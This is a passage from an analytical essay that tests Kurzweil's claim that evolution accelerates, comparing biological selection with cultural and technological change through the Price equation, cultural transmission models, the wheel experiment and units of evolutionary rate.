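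In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) call this variational change and contrast it with transformational change, in which every member of a group changes in the same way. For example, the stars as a whole evolve because each star burns steadily, swells into a red giant, shrinks to a white dwarf and goes out. Lamarck's theory of evolution was also transformational, since he thought giraffes' necks grew longer because each giraffe stretched its own. In a transformational process, the stages come in a fixed order, each makes the next possible, and they can reach only one end.

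The two biologists add that, as far as anyone knows, only living organisms have a variational history. If that is right, premise 1 fails in the strictest sense of evolution. But they assert this in one sentence, without argument, and Lewontin's own conditions allow for cultural inheritance, so each case needs checking separately.

### Order, and whose purpose it serves

Kurzweil uses "evolution" to mean change that builds on its own increasing "order". In his statement of the law for Edge, he defines order as information that fits a purpose. In his account, a random string of digits has no order because it carries no information. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 is regular but carries almost no information, since we can predict the rest after the first few digits. A recording of radiation from space does carry information, but a recording twice as long has no deeper order. Order also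 differs from complexity, because a simpler scientific theory may fit its purpose better than a complicated one.

This is a sensible definition for an engineer, who begins by deciding what a device is for. Kurzweil says that the key to any evolutionary process is "defining the problem". His example is a computer program that evolves investment strategies to make money, a purpose that an investor chose. He says the purpose in the evolution of life is to survive, but nobody chose that purpose for bacteria. Biologists who speak of purpose here are using shorthand for the fact that bacteria that fail to divide leave no descendants.

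Fit also depends on surroundings. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let an enzyme copy RNA molecules in a test tube. When they added a substance that hindered copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. If copying is the purpose, the mutant's information fits it about twice as well as the original's with the substance and no better without it, even though the mutant's sequence is the same in both cases.

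A custom can serve several people's purposes at once, or one person's at the expense of another's. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2020) suggests in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that where a successful career leaves less time for children, the people whom others admire and imitate will tend to have few. The custom of having small families then spreads even though it lowers the number of descendants. It suits a couple who want careers, disappoints parents who want grandchildren, and does badly by the standard that Kurzweil applies to life. Whether order has increased therefore depends on which purpose we use to measure it.

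With computer chips, the purposes belong to the people who make and buy them. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), an American computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, doubts that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater, because a computer has a function only for people who know what to do with it. He also describes a task he wanted done that became slower even though chips had improved. An old laptop had taken an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, he had a machine that was far faster in every respect, but the indexing ran overnight, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

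In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil writes that greater size may or may not help a dinosaur, whereas better price-performance clearly helps a technology. This is a reasonable answer for chips, but it makes a common scale harder to find. We can measure a dinosaur's size, but by his own account it doesn't track the animal's fitness, and computations per dollar don't apply to dinosaurs. Biologists can count a bacterium's descendants per hour, but there is no agreed unit for customs. In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, El Mouden, André and colleagues report that researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of fitness in culture, and propose one.

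Kurzweil needs such a scale because he claims that order "increases exponentially". A ranking from worse to better would show only that order increases. Suppose that successive chips have 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 components. The number of components grows exponentially, but if each doubling makes the chip one step more useful to its owner, usefulness grows linearly, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Both scales rank the chips the same way, and the definition of order doesn't specify which to use. The claim that order grows exponentially therefore has no definite meaning until someone supplies a unit.

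### A star, a bacterium, a language and a chip

The table applies the four senses to four cases.

| Case | Change over time | Growth of order | Descent with modification | Variation, inheritance and selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing star | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bacterial population | Yes | Only relative to its surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Yes | Not clearly | Yes | In part |
| Successive computer chips | Yes | Yes, by buyers' standards | Yes, if we trace designs | In part |

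The star fails three of the four tests. It has no purpose that its information could fit. New stars form partly from the debris of old ones, but they don't resemble them the way offspring resemble their parents.

Languages plainly descend from one another, as French, Spanish and Italian do from Latin, but it is much less clear that they have become more ordered. Latin nouns change their endings to show who did what to whom, while French speakers rely mostly on word order, and both systems work. It is also unclear whether selection shapes languages. Lewens recounts in *Cultural Selection* (2024) that Darwin quoted the linguist Max Müller on the struggle for life among words, in which shorter and easier forms win, and called this natural selection. Nettle thinks Darwin may well have been wrong. If learners tend to shorten the words they hear, short forms will spread even when nobody prefers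 them.

New chips derive from earlier ones through drawings and design files, and buyers select among rival products. But this selection explains only part of the improvement. If every manufacturer's chips sold equally well this year, next year's would still have more components, because engineers would have redesigned them.

Defining evolution as change over time is the only way to cover all four cases, but that definition explains very little about any of them. It gives no reason to expect a process to speed up, slow down or move in a particular direction. The Sun will spend about ten billion years burning hydrogen in its core, pass through its red-giant stage much faster, and then cool more and more slowly as a white dwarf. Both the speeding up and the slowing down count as evolution in this sense. Kurzweil needs a definition nearly as loose for his six epochs, because the first consists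 of physics and chemistry, before anything could reproduce.

### Universal Darwinism

A defender of premise 1 could reply that selection also lies behind the engineers' redesigns. This position, called universal Darwinism, holds that only selection can produce a good fit between a thing and the demands on it, including the fit of an animal to its habitat, a tool to its job and a theory to the facts. Lewens traces the position to a 1983 essay by the biologist Richard Dawkins and regards the psychologist Donald Campbell as perhaps its most significant defender. It can cover such different cases because selection is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "substrate-neutral", meaning that it depends on the three conditions and not on what the varying things are made of.

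Campbell addresses the objection that people design things intelligently. A kayak builder doesn't combine skins, bone and leaves at random to see what floats, because he already knows that most combinations would fail. Campbell accepts this but asks how anyone came to know it. Earlier knowledge may have guided the discovery, but then that knowledge needs explaining too. Since knowledge had a beginning, people or their animal ancestors must at some point have tried things without knowing what would work, and kept what did. Intelligence is therefore a shortcut that developed through earlier blind variation and selective retention.

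This is a strong argument, and it holds even if inventors are intelligent. Lewens, who is not a universal Darwinist, observes that no inventor has been insightful enough to produce the steam engine or the personal computer in a form that needed no improvement. Moderately good designs spread, and many more people can then tinker with them. Selection can therefore contribute to a design even when each alteration is deliberate.

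Still, the argument gives Kurzweil less than he needs, because it doesn't settle where selection happens. Selection might act on techniques in a workshop, ideas in an inventor's head, or genes over millions of years. Lewens suggests that the psychologist Steven Pinker holds a view of this kind while giving little importance to selection among cultural items. Universal Darwinism could then be true even if selection among chips contributed almost nothing to their history. The argument also has no bearing on pace. Even if people can reason only because of blind trial and error among our ancestors, an engineer may now find in an afternoon what blind search would take a million years to find, or might never find, and we can't tell which from the origin of her abilities.

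### Lanier's objection

In a 2000 essay, Lanier attacked a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism" and associated with Kurzweil, among others. One of them is that what Darwin described in biology, or something like it, is the single best account of all creativity and culture. In his reply in Edge, Kurzweil rejected the label and said the essay misrepresented his views.

Lanier asks why evolution produced such good feet, claws, fins and paws but never the wheel. He argues that blind evolution is brilliant at optimizing but bad at strategy. In his account, it improves what is already there and gets stuck when every small change makes things worse, whereas people planned their way to the wheel. The wheel isn't his best example, because many bacteria swim with rotating filaments. He also concedes that hands and DNA may have followed similar processes and simply had access to different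 inventions.

He is more persuasive when he distinguishes an ability's origin from how it works. He suggests that the brain may do something in rational thought that originated in a Darwinian process but that such a process cannot explain. Campbell's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the ability's origin. Darwin's *Descent of Man* contains an example. As Lewens reads it, Darwin uses selection to explain the first social instincts, but explains later improvements in moral rules through language, experience and reasoning instead.

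Lanier also objects that there is no evolutionary "force" like electromagnetism. Every photon has the same story, while each animal and plant has a different one, and evolution is a principle we discern in those stories, not a force that directs them. This objection bears on Kurzweil's law more than the wheel does. We could forecast what the next photon will do from electromagnetism, but to make a forecast from selection we must also know the variants, their surroundings and how they reproduce. Matthen and Ariew (2002) make a related point about the everyday idea of fitness, on which some organisms have a heritable advantage over others. This idea is only comparative, so we can't use it to predict how large an evolutionary change will be.

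### One equation for genes and pots

The most general mathematical description of selection is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between successors and their predecessors. In words:

average number of successors × change in the average trait = selection term + transmission term

and in symbols:

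w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is the trait, such as the thickness of a pot's wall, and *w* is the number of successors an individual has. A bar and E both mean an average, and Δz is how far successors differ from the individual they learned or inherited from. The covariance, cov(w, z), is negative when individuals with a low value of the trait have more successors.

In a hypothetical village, half the potters make walls 10 mm thick and train one apprentice each, while the other half make walls 6 mm thick and train three each. Every apprentice deliberately makes walls 1 mm thinner than the teacher's. Wall thickness initially averages 8 mm, and the potters train an average of two apprentices each.

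To get the covariance, we multiply each potter's distance from the average thickness by their distance from the average number of apprentices, then average the results. A thick-walled potter is 2 mm above average in thickness and one apprentice below average, which gives −2. A thin-walled potter is 2 mm below and one apprentice above, which also gives −2, so the average is −2. For the transmission term, we multiply each potter's number of apprentices by the −1 mm change in thickness, which gives −1 for the thick-walled potters and −3 for the thin-walled ones, or −2 on average. The two terms add up to −4, and dividing by the average of two apprentices gives a fall of 2 mm, from 8 to 6. Selection accounts for 1 mm of this fall and design for the other.

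We can check this by listing the apprentices. For every one who makes 9 mm walls, three make 5 mm walls, and the average of 9, 5, 5 and 5 is 6.

The same fall could have come about in other ways:

| Apprentices per 10 mm potter | Apprentices per 6 mm potter | Change each apprentice makes | Due to selection | Due to design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 mm thinner | −1 mm | −1 mm |
| 0 | 4 | none | −2 mm | 0 |
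| 2 | 2 | 2 mm thinner | 0 | −2 mm |
| 3 | 1 | 3 mm thinner | +1 mm | −3 mm |

In the last row, the walls get thinner even though selection favours thick ones. An archaeologist who knew only the average thickness in each generation could not tell the four villages apart. Similarly, three different processes produced almost identical graphs when Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over twenty generations. Songs became simpler when learners preferred simple songs, when they chose teachers at random but forgot details, and even when they preferred the teachers with the most elaborate songs but lost more through forgetting than that preference added.

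In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA whatever it codes for and mutations have no bias towards being useful. Biologists can therefore usually attribute a lasting trend towards better design to selection. For pots, songs and chips the term can be large, because people change what they pass on (culture researchers call this guided variation when the changes are meant as improvements). Nettle would keep the word "Darwinian" for cases where much of the design comes from selection, and notes that in Lamarck's theory it comes from changes made during transmission.

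Genes and pots fit the same equation because it is an identity, so the fit doesn't support premise 1. Given any two generations with known links between them, the equation's two terms add up to the change that has already happened. Baravalle and Luque (2022), in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, defend it as a good way to formalize cultural evolution while granting that it has no definite empirical content. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, says the main obstacle to a unified Darwinian theory of culture is that cultural cases differ so much from one another, some coming much closer to genetics than others. These differences remain even though the equation can record them.

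It doesn't set a pace either, since a generation of potters could last five years or twenty-five. If the potters who make thicker pots keep training one apprentice each and those who make thinner pots keep training three, the average thickness falls by 2 mm in the first generation, 1.6 mm in the second and about 1.3 mm in the third. Change slows down because there are fewer makers of thick pots left to replace. Change could speed up in a different village if better pots somehow let each generation train faster, but we would have to add that assumption ourselves.

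### Where the argument changes senses

Premise 1 sounds most plausible as a claim about descent with modification, since bacteria, languages and chips all have it. But descent with modification doesn't imply acceleration. Premise 2 requires a process that improves its own methods, as when engineers use computers to design computers, which is closer to growth of order. The graph behind premise 3 includes notable events of any kind, even an asteroid collision in the version Modis compiled, so premise 3 requires only change over time. Premise 4, that the outcome doesn't depend on choices, would follow most easily from transformational change, which has fixed stages and a single end. The six epochs look more like the life of a star than like bacteria competing in a flask.

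Within a single page, Kurzweil defines order as fit to a purpose and concludes that it grows exponentially. He supports this with the number of components on a chip, the price of computation, and then the time between paradigm shifts. These are different quantities, and he gives no rule for converting any of them into order.

He could avoid the problem by defining an evolutionary process throughout as one whose products make its next round faster. Premise 2 would then be true almost by definition, but Premise 1 would become much harder to defend, because he would have to show separately that biology, culture and technology each work like this. Computer design arguably does. The bacteria in the broth don't meet the definition, because after the fast strain takes over, its descendants still divide every 20 minutes.

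## How culture and invention differ from natural selection

Culture and invention can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they differ from biological evolution in where new variants come from, how variants pass between individuals, and what determines which variants spread. These differences weaken Premise 1 if they change how the process behaves.

### Where new variants come from

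A useful mutation is no more likely to occur because an organism needs it. *Foresight in cultural evolution* (Mesoudi 2007) recounts the classic evidence, an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. They grew many separate colonies of bacteria, exposed each to a virus, and found that the number of survivors varied widely between colonies. If the virus itself had triggered resistance, the numbers would have been similar. Wide variation is expected if resistance had been arising by chance all along, because a mutant that appeared five divisions before the virus would have left 32 resistant cells and one that appeared just beforehand would have left one.

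Later experiments qualified this result. Starving *E. coli* bacteria mutate faster, which makes it more likely that one of them will gain the ability to use a new food. But the proportion of helpful mutations does not rise.

People can aim at a particular improvement. Kurzweil gives an example in *The Singularity Is Near*, although he uses it to illustrate the life cycle of a technology. A harpsichord plucks its strings, so striking a key harder barely makes the note louder. In the early eighteenth century, Bartolomeo Cristofori set out to fix this and built the first piano. Because he knew what was wrong, he could ignore most possible changes to the harpsichord. His instrument was not an immediate success, and other makers kept refining it until Alpheus Babcock patented a complete cast-iron frame in 1825.

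*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) reports a study of violin sound holes, which changed from circles in the tenth century to the modern f-shape in the eighteenth and made the sound much stronger. The shape changed so gradually that small errors in workmanship could have supplied all the variation. Makers then copied the violins that sounded better. Hardly anyone would guess that an f-shape works better than a circle, and no one lives long enough to try all the alternatives. In the early nineteenth century, Savart and Chanot used the science of their day to design a trapezoidal violin and a guitar-shaped one. Both had poorer acoustics than ordinary violins, and makers abandoned them.

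The study shows that random errors would have been enough to change the holes, but it doesn't rule out that some makers tried to improve them. Still, the violin's development was much closer to natural selection than the piano's. Technological development itself therefore involves more than one mechanism.

### Parents, peers and elders

People get their genes from their parents but can learn from anyone. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman built mathematical models of this in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), using terms from the study of infectious disease. Vertical transmission is from parents to children, horizontal transmission is between people of the same generation, and oblique transmission is from older people to younger ones who are not their children.

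A simple case of vertical transmission shows how the models work. Suppose that couples form at random and that a share *p* of adults have a certain custom. Children always adopt it if both parents have it, never if neither does, and with probability *b* if one does. Both parents have the custom in a share *p*² of couples and exactly one has it in a share 2*p*(1 − *p*), so in the next generation the share is

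*p*′ = *p*² + 2*b p*(1 − *p*)

and the change from one generation to the next is

*p*′ − *p* = (2*b* − 1) *p*(1 − *p*).

If 10 percent of adults have the custom and *b* is 60 percent, the share rises to 11.8 percent. The custom spreads even though families that have it are no larger than others. Genes rarely have this advantage, because a parent who carries two versions of a gene normally passes each to about half the offspring. This corresponds to a *b* of one half, which leaves the share unchanged.

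A habit that passes between friends, rather than from parent to child, can spread many times within one generation, even if it harms the people who adopt it. A teacher with thirty pupils can make a whole class alike in a year, whereas children who learn only from their parents preserve the differences between families. Customs often spread by several routes. Mesoudi cites fieldwork showing that women learned food taboos for pregnancy mainly from their mothers and from older women of high standing.

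### Copying others and improving on them

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended these models in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) by asking whom and what learners prefer to copy. A learner may copy a tool because it works, or copy a successful person without knowing which habits made that person successful. Players of the board game Go, for instance, copy opening moves from winners. These preferences favour some variants over others, so Mesoudi calls the process cultural selection.

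Copying the majority is another such preference, and it need not improve anything. Suppose each learner looks at three people and does what most of them do. In one round of copying, a practice that 60 percent of people follow rises to about 65 percent, one at 40 percent falls to about 35, and one at 10 percent falls to under 3. A better technique that starts out rare will disappear unless its advantage is large enough for people to notice it and go against the majority. Majority copying therefore keeps neighbouring groups different from each other and slows the spread of inventions.

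Boyd and Richerson's other main addition was a model of guided variation, in which people improve on what they have learned. In its simplest form, every learner moves a fixed fraction of the way towards some preferred value. For example, hunters who all use 40-gram arrows might find by practice that 20 grams would be better. If each generation closes a quarter of the gap, the arrows weigh 35 grams after one generation and about 31 after two. Selection doesn't cause this change, because all the arrows were identical at the start.

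Mesoudi compared selection with directed alteration in a simulation. Each person had a trait scored from 0 to 100, and everyone began near 10. In the selection version, learners sometimes copied the highest scorer of the previous generation, otherwise copied someone at random, and made small undirected errors. In the directed version, they always copied someone at random, but their alterations tended to raise the score. Scores rose towards 100 in both versions. Selection worked faster in larger populations because they contained more variants to choose from, while directed alteration worked at the same speed regardless of population size.

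This gives researchers one way to tell the mechanisms apart when the trend alone could fit either, as in the pottery villages. European painters, for instance, may each have begun to show sitters looking straight at the viewer, or novices may have copied the painters who already did. The shape of the trend is a less reliable guide because, although selection typically produces an S-curve, directed alteration can too if some people alter things more readily than others.

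Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, trace a dispute in the field to how faithfully people copy ideas. Some researchers think that learners mostly preserve what they copy, so that culture changes through selection among variants. Others think that learners reconstruct an idea each time they acquire it, so that it gradually shifts towards forms that people find easy or striking. Mesoudi's later paper treats the difference as a matter of degree, which varies between domains such as medicine and music. In one experiment, people both selected and altered stories, preferring to pass on disgusting ones and making the others more disgusting as they retold them.

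### Branches that join again

Once two animal species have been separate for long enough, they can no longer interbreed, so an improvement in one cannot pass to the other. A mouse cannot acquire wings from a bat, for example. Inventors, however, can combine features from separate lines of technology. In the 1820s, instrument makers in Paris created the cornet by fitting valves to the post horn, the coiled horn that coachmen blew to announce the mail. German makers had developed the valves about a decade earlier for other brass instruments, so the cornet has two lines of ancestors.

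In "Phylogenetics and Material Cultural Evolution" (2007), the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge and the biologist Ilya Tëmkin studied cornets and a family of Baltic stringed instruments using a method that biologists use to reconstruct family trees. A researcher lists the features of each species and looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes. Unlike trees of extinct animals, the instrument trees could be checked against a written record, because historians know a good deal about who made which instruments and when. The trees did not match that history well. Makers had borrowed features from their rivals and revived features from older designs.

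Borrowing defeats the method because a tree cannot show a trait passing from one branch to another. If a maker copies a new valve from a competitor's cornet, the tree will wrongly show either that both instruments inherited the valve from a common ancestor or that the valve appeared twice independently.

Merging also changes what a lineage needs to improve. *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?* (2020) simulated agents facing increasingly complex problems. When agents could innovate only by making small additions to what they had, they did best if little information was lost in copying. When they could also combine existing solutions, faithful copying was neither necessary nor sufficient, and losing more information helped because it exposed combinations they would otherwise have missed. A simulation can show only that this is possible. But if inventors who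 combine things can do without accurate copying, that would be a real difference from natural selection, which cannot accumulate small improvements without it.

The contrast with biology is weaker outside the animals. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, and bread wheat descends from three wild grasses. The energy-producing parts of our cells descend from a bacterium that once lived independently. The first complex cells, one of the milestones on Kurzweil's graph, therefore came from a merger. Culture also branches sometimes, as Latin did into the Romance languages. English, however, took its basic grammar from one branch of its language family and much of its vocabulary from another.

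The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner and the writer William Rosen used such cases in "Spaces of the Possible" (2014) to argue against what they call a wall between biological and technological innovation. They review nine features the two share. Both involve trial and error, transfer information between lineages, produce the same solution several times independently, and have bursts of change between long quiet periods.

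Wagner and Rosen's explanation is that evolving populations and engineers search similar kinds of space. A small protein might be a chain of 100 amino acids, each of one of twenty types. That allows about 10¹³⁰ different chains, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no process could test more than a tiny fraction of them. But many of the chains do the same job and are linked by single amino acid changes, so a population's protein can change a great deal while still working, and can come within reach of a new function. Wagner and Rosen think that technological designs occupy spaces with a comparable structure.

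They make a good case that Gould and others have exaggerated the divide between biological evolution and cultural or technological change, especially in how information is transferred. Yet processes that share a space of possibilities may search it in different ways. A beginner who moves chess pieces at random and a grandmaster face the same possible games, but the grandmaster explores them very differently and finds good moves much faster.

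### Whether culture evolves at all

In his 1987 essay "The Panda's Thumb of Technology", the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould calls biological evolution a bad analogue for cultural change. Culture changes much faster. People pass on what they learn during their lives, as Lamarck believed animals passed on traits they had acquired. Cultural lineages also exchange material, whereas biological lineages stay separate. Gould did see a deeper similarity in how historical accidents shape both. The QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had already settled on it, much as the panda makes do with a wrist bone for a thumb. That similarity doesn't support Kurzweil's argument, because it makes the outcome depend on accidents.

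In "Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), the historian Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin went further and rejected two kinds of theory. The older kind arranges societies in stages of progress. Fracchia and Lewontin object that its standard of progress is arbitrary and that it ranks living peoples as more or less advanced. The newer kind borrows from Darwin and looks for cultural equivalents of mutation, inheritance and selection. They object that it oversimplifies how people acquire a culture, as if each person collected separate items, and that it leaves out social power and the particular history of each society. They doubt that historians gain anything by replacing the word "history" with "evolution".

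The British sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in "Culture Does Evolve" (2005) that the information people inherit from one another and act on meets the conditions for selection, and that these conditions imply neither stages nor progress. His wider theory also addresses power by separating behaviour that people pick up by imitation and learning from behaviour that institutions impose on them. Fracchia and Lewontin responded in the same journal with "The Price of Metaphor". They still maintained that talk of selection only redescribes, in borrowed terms, events that historians must explain in other ways.

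Their objection about separate items now looks weak, because selection still works in Mesoudi's simulation, where the trait is a continuous quantity and no one copies it exactly. The models are also useful. The violin study measured how fast the sound holes changed and compared this with the rate that errors in workmanship would produce. A historian with only documents about violin makers could not have reached that result.

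The objection about power is stronger. France introduced the metric system in 1795, but people kept using the old measures, and the government made metric units compulsory from 1840. A modeller can represent this as a sudden increase in the rate at which people adopt metres. The equation will then fit, but the whole explanation is the law that caused the increase. Runciman can call the law an institutional practice that won out over others, but he would still have to turn to French politics to explain why it won.

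Gould's points about acquired improvements and merging lineages also still hold, with the exceptions for bacteria and plants. Cultural change can still be called evolution in a broad sense, but these differences make it risky to apply results about animals, such as the need for accurate copying or for existing variation, to inventions. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* reaches a related conclusion by comparing human culture with animal cultures and with inheritance in animals that does not depend on DNA sequence. It finds that cumulative change and accurate transmission are not unique to humans. It concludes that human culture is special because the range of what it can contain is open-ended, rather than because of other candidates such as acquired characters or non-random variation.

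### The wheel experiment

Gould's contrast depends partly on how well people understand what they are doing when they improve something. Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd and Mesoudi, tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could slide to any of twelve positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. How fast a wheel descends depends on how close the weights are to the axle, since a compact wheel is easier to set spinning, and on where its centre of mass is, since a wheel that starts with its weight high and to one side gets a better initial push.

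The participants, students in Lille, worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts to build a fast wheel and could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Payment depended partly on how well the next person did, so everyone had a reason to pass on a good wheel. Afterwards, each person predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
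|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Time to cover the track at that speed | about 29 seconds | about 25 seconds |
| Average understanding score (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have gone at about 154 metres per hour, so the chains of students closed roughly 70% of the gap in speed between the first wheels and the best possible one. The students answered better than they would have by guessing, but those at the end of a chain showed no more understanding than those at the start.

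In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. These wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 32 got one that covered a single factor, 18 got an irrelevant one, and only 6 got one that covered both factors. Those who read that the weights should be near the axle built compact, balanced wheels. They came to understand that factor better and the other factor worse, probably because they never built a wheel that would have shown them the other factor's effect.

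Critics question how blind the search was. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who studies how traditions last, argues that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding: "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques." He points out that the students avoided settings that would have harmed both acceleration and speed. The experimenters agree that intuition narrowed the search and sped it up, though Boyd thinks the evidence as a whole still favours gradual cultural improvement over individual reasoning. The numbers partly support Morin. A chain tried only 25 of the 20,736 possible wheels and came close to the best, so either good wheels were common or the students had some idea where to look.

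The result about understanding is also less secure than the result about speed, because François Osiurak and colleagues partly replicated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did increase along with the wheels' performance. The original experiment is still good evidence that people can improve a device without a correct theory of it. But the participants only adjusted a wheel whose parts the experimenters had already chosen, and they received an exact score within half a minute. They did not have to invent the device, decide what it was for, or work for years before finding out whether it worked.

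### What foresight changes

The psychologist Nick Chater expressed the usual objection by calling culture the work of "sighted watchmakers", in contrast to the blind watchmaker of Richard Dawkins's book on natural selection. Mesoudi replied in 2007 that such critics confuse foresight with clairvoyance. An inventor forecasts from experience and may be wrong, so some process still has to sort the good forecasts from the bad.

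He adds that evolved animals have a kind of foresight too. Rats that fall ill readily learn to avoid a taste or smell, but not a sight or sound, and food is the most likely cause of a stomach upset. Honey bees learn to recognize a flower first by its scent, then its colour, then its shape, from the most reliable clue to the least. Selection produced these biases from past regularities, and they direct what the animals try next, but biologists still consider bees subject to Darwinian evolution.

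These examples show that foresight can coexist with selection, though bees and engineers differ in how much they can foresee. A bee's bias applies to flowers and changes over many generations, while Cristofori could reason about a mechanism that nobody had built.

Mesoudi's remaining argument is that human foresight is poor. Accidents led to penicillin, X-rays, Teflon and many other discoveries. Thomas Edison meant his phonograph of 1877 mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music, which became its main purpose. But he did build a machine that recorded sound, as he had intended. An inventor can misjudge what customers will want and still predict well which arrangement of parts will work, so mistakes about the market are weak evidence of poor technical foresight. Edison's notebooks fit this reading, since they show him relying on a few general strategies, such as following several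 lines of investigation at once and reusing a component from one invention in another.

In *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021), Mesoudi argues that cultural variation is directed in several ways, but that this does not invalidate the study of cultural evolution. He thinks researchers who insist that variation is blind are as mistaken as those who reject the whole approach, and he asks them to study the different sources of direction instead.

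Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, treats the dispute as a matter of degree. At one end of the scale, variants arise with no information about what will succeed, as in mutation. At the other end is learning towards a known target, such as practising a tennis serve, where the learner uses each error to correct the next attempt. Invention lies in between. Inventors need creativity because they do not already know the way to a solution, but they are not simply guessing, because the brain constantly predicts what an untried step will lead to and is right more often than chance.

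A search needs fewer trials when it relies more on design and less on selection. Suppose that only one of 1,000 possible designs works. Someone who tests them in random order, without repeats, will need about 500 tests on average. An engineer who can rule out nine tenths of the designs on paper will need about 50. An engineer who can work out the answer will need only one test to confirm it, and selection among physical designs will contribute nothing. All three generate candidates and keep what works, so in that sense they use the same process and differ only in how well they search. But as the engineer's knowledge increases, the process moves from pure selection to pure design, and the number of tests falls by a factor of about 500.

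Judging by its title, the passage "Farsighted Evolution" in *The Singularity Is Near* should address this difference. Kurzweil describes how far living things have been able to observe. Early organisms sensed chemicals a few millimetres away, animals with eyes saw for miles, and people with telescopes see more than thirteen billion light years. He does the same for memory, from single cells that retained information for seconds to written records that last for thousands of years. In effect, he answers that farsightedness is itself a product of evolution and has grown continuously from the first cells to humans.

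That is a reasonable defence of continuity, and it agrees with Mesoudi's point about bees. But foresight is different from seeing farther or keeping longer records. A telescope shows distant galaxies as they were in the past, and a written record preserves past events. Both can help someone predict which design will work, but Kurzweil's list doesn't measure whether predictions improved. His example of computer-aided design is better evidence of foresight, because engineers can use it to reject a faulty circuit before building it.

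Dietrich comes closer to supporting Kurzweil. He argues that knowledge improves prediction, that better prediction makes the search for new ideas less blind, and that the search adds to knowledge, so that creative work changes how creative work is done. This would be the kind of feedback that the law of accelerating returns describes. But it depends on inventors being able to learn which changes are worth trying, and mutation has no comparable ability. Under Premise 1, foresight can count as better search within one broad family of processes. The feedback that might make technology speed up would then come from an ability that mutation and natural selection lack, though, and those two processes account for most of the billions of years on Kurzweil's graph.

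## Whether biological and cultural rates can be compared

Two processes can work by different mechanisms and still have speeds that we can measure on one scale. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that the most advanced mammals have added about one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while people roughly double the computational capacity of computers every year. He grants that neither brain size nor computer capacity alone determines intelligence, but he calls both enabling factors.

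Kurzweil's comparison of brain volume with computational capacity is not a fair one, because it uses different quantities, in different units, over intervals that differ in length by a factor of 100,000. Brain volume is an amount of tissue, while computational capacity is the amount of work a machine can do. Measured in cubic inches, computers have shrunk. The one Kurzweil used in 1968, then the most powerful in New England, stood in a huge room and had one megabyte of memory. The two figures also describe different kinds of growth, since the one for brains is an amount added in each interval and the one for computers is a multiple.

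Adding a cubic inch (about 16 cubic centimetres) every 100,000 years is linear growth, so the percentage growth rate falls as the brain gets bigger. A cubic inch adds 4 percent to a brain of 400 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's, but only 1.2 percent to a modern human brain of 1,350. Kurzweil probably meant the figure as a rough average, so it is only weak evidence against his law, but it doesn't show exponential growth in biology either.

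### Darwins and haldanes

Biologists have had a unit for proportional change since 1949, when the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin. A trait changes at a rate of one darwin if it grows or shrinks by a factor of *e*, about 2.718, in a million years:

rate in darwins = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / *t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average measurements at the start and the end, *t* is the time between them in millions of years, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, a mouse lineage and an elephant lineage that both grow by 10 percent in the same time have the same rate.

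Suppose a bone becomes 10 percent longer in 100 years. The natural logarithm of 1.1 is 0.0953, and 100 years is 0.0001 million years, so the rate is about 953 darwins. If the same increase takes a million years, the rate is about 0.095 darwins.

Measured in darwins, a modern human brain that gains a cubic inch in 100,000 years changes at a rate of about 0.12, while a computer that doubles its capacity in a year changes at about 693,000. The second rate is nearly six million times the first, but the two describe different quantities over very different intervals. Even the choice between length and volume affects the result. An animal that grows by 10 percent in every direction over a century changes at 953 darwins in length and 2,859 in volume.

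Haldane himself thought that the generation was a more suitable unit of time for evolution by selection. The American palaeontologist Philip Gingerich later turned this suggestion into a second unit, the haldane, which measures change in standard deviations per generation. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the individuals in a population are spread around their average.)

rate in haldanes = (change in the average of ln *x*) / (standard deviation of ln *x* × number of generations)

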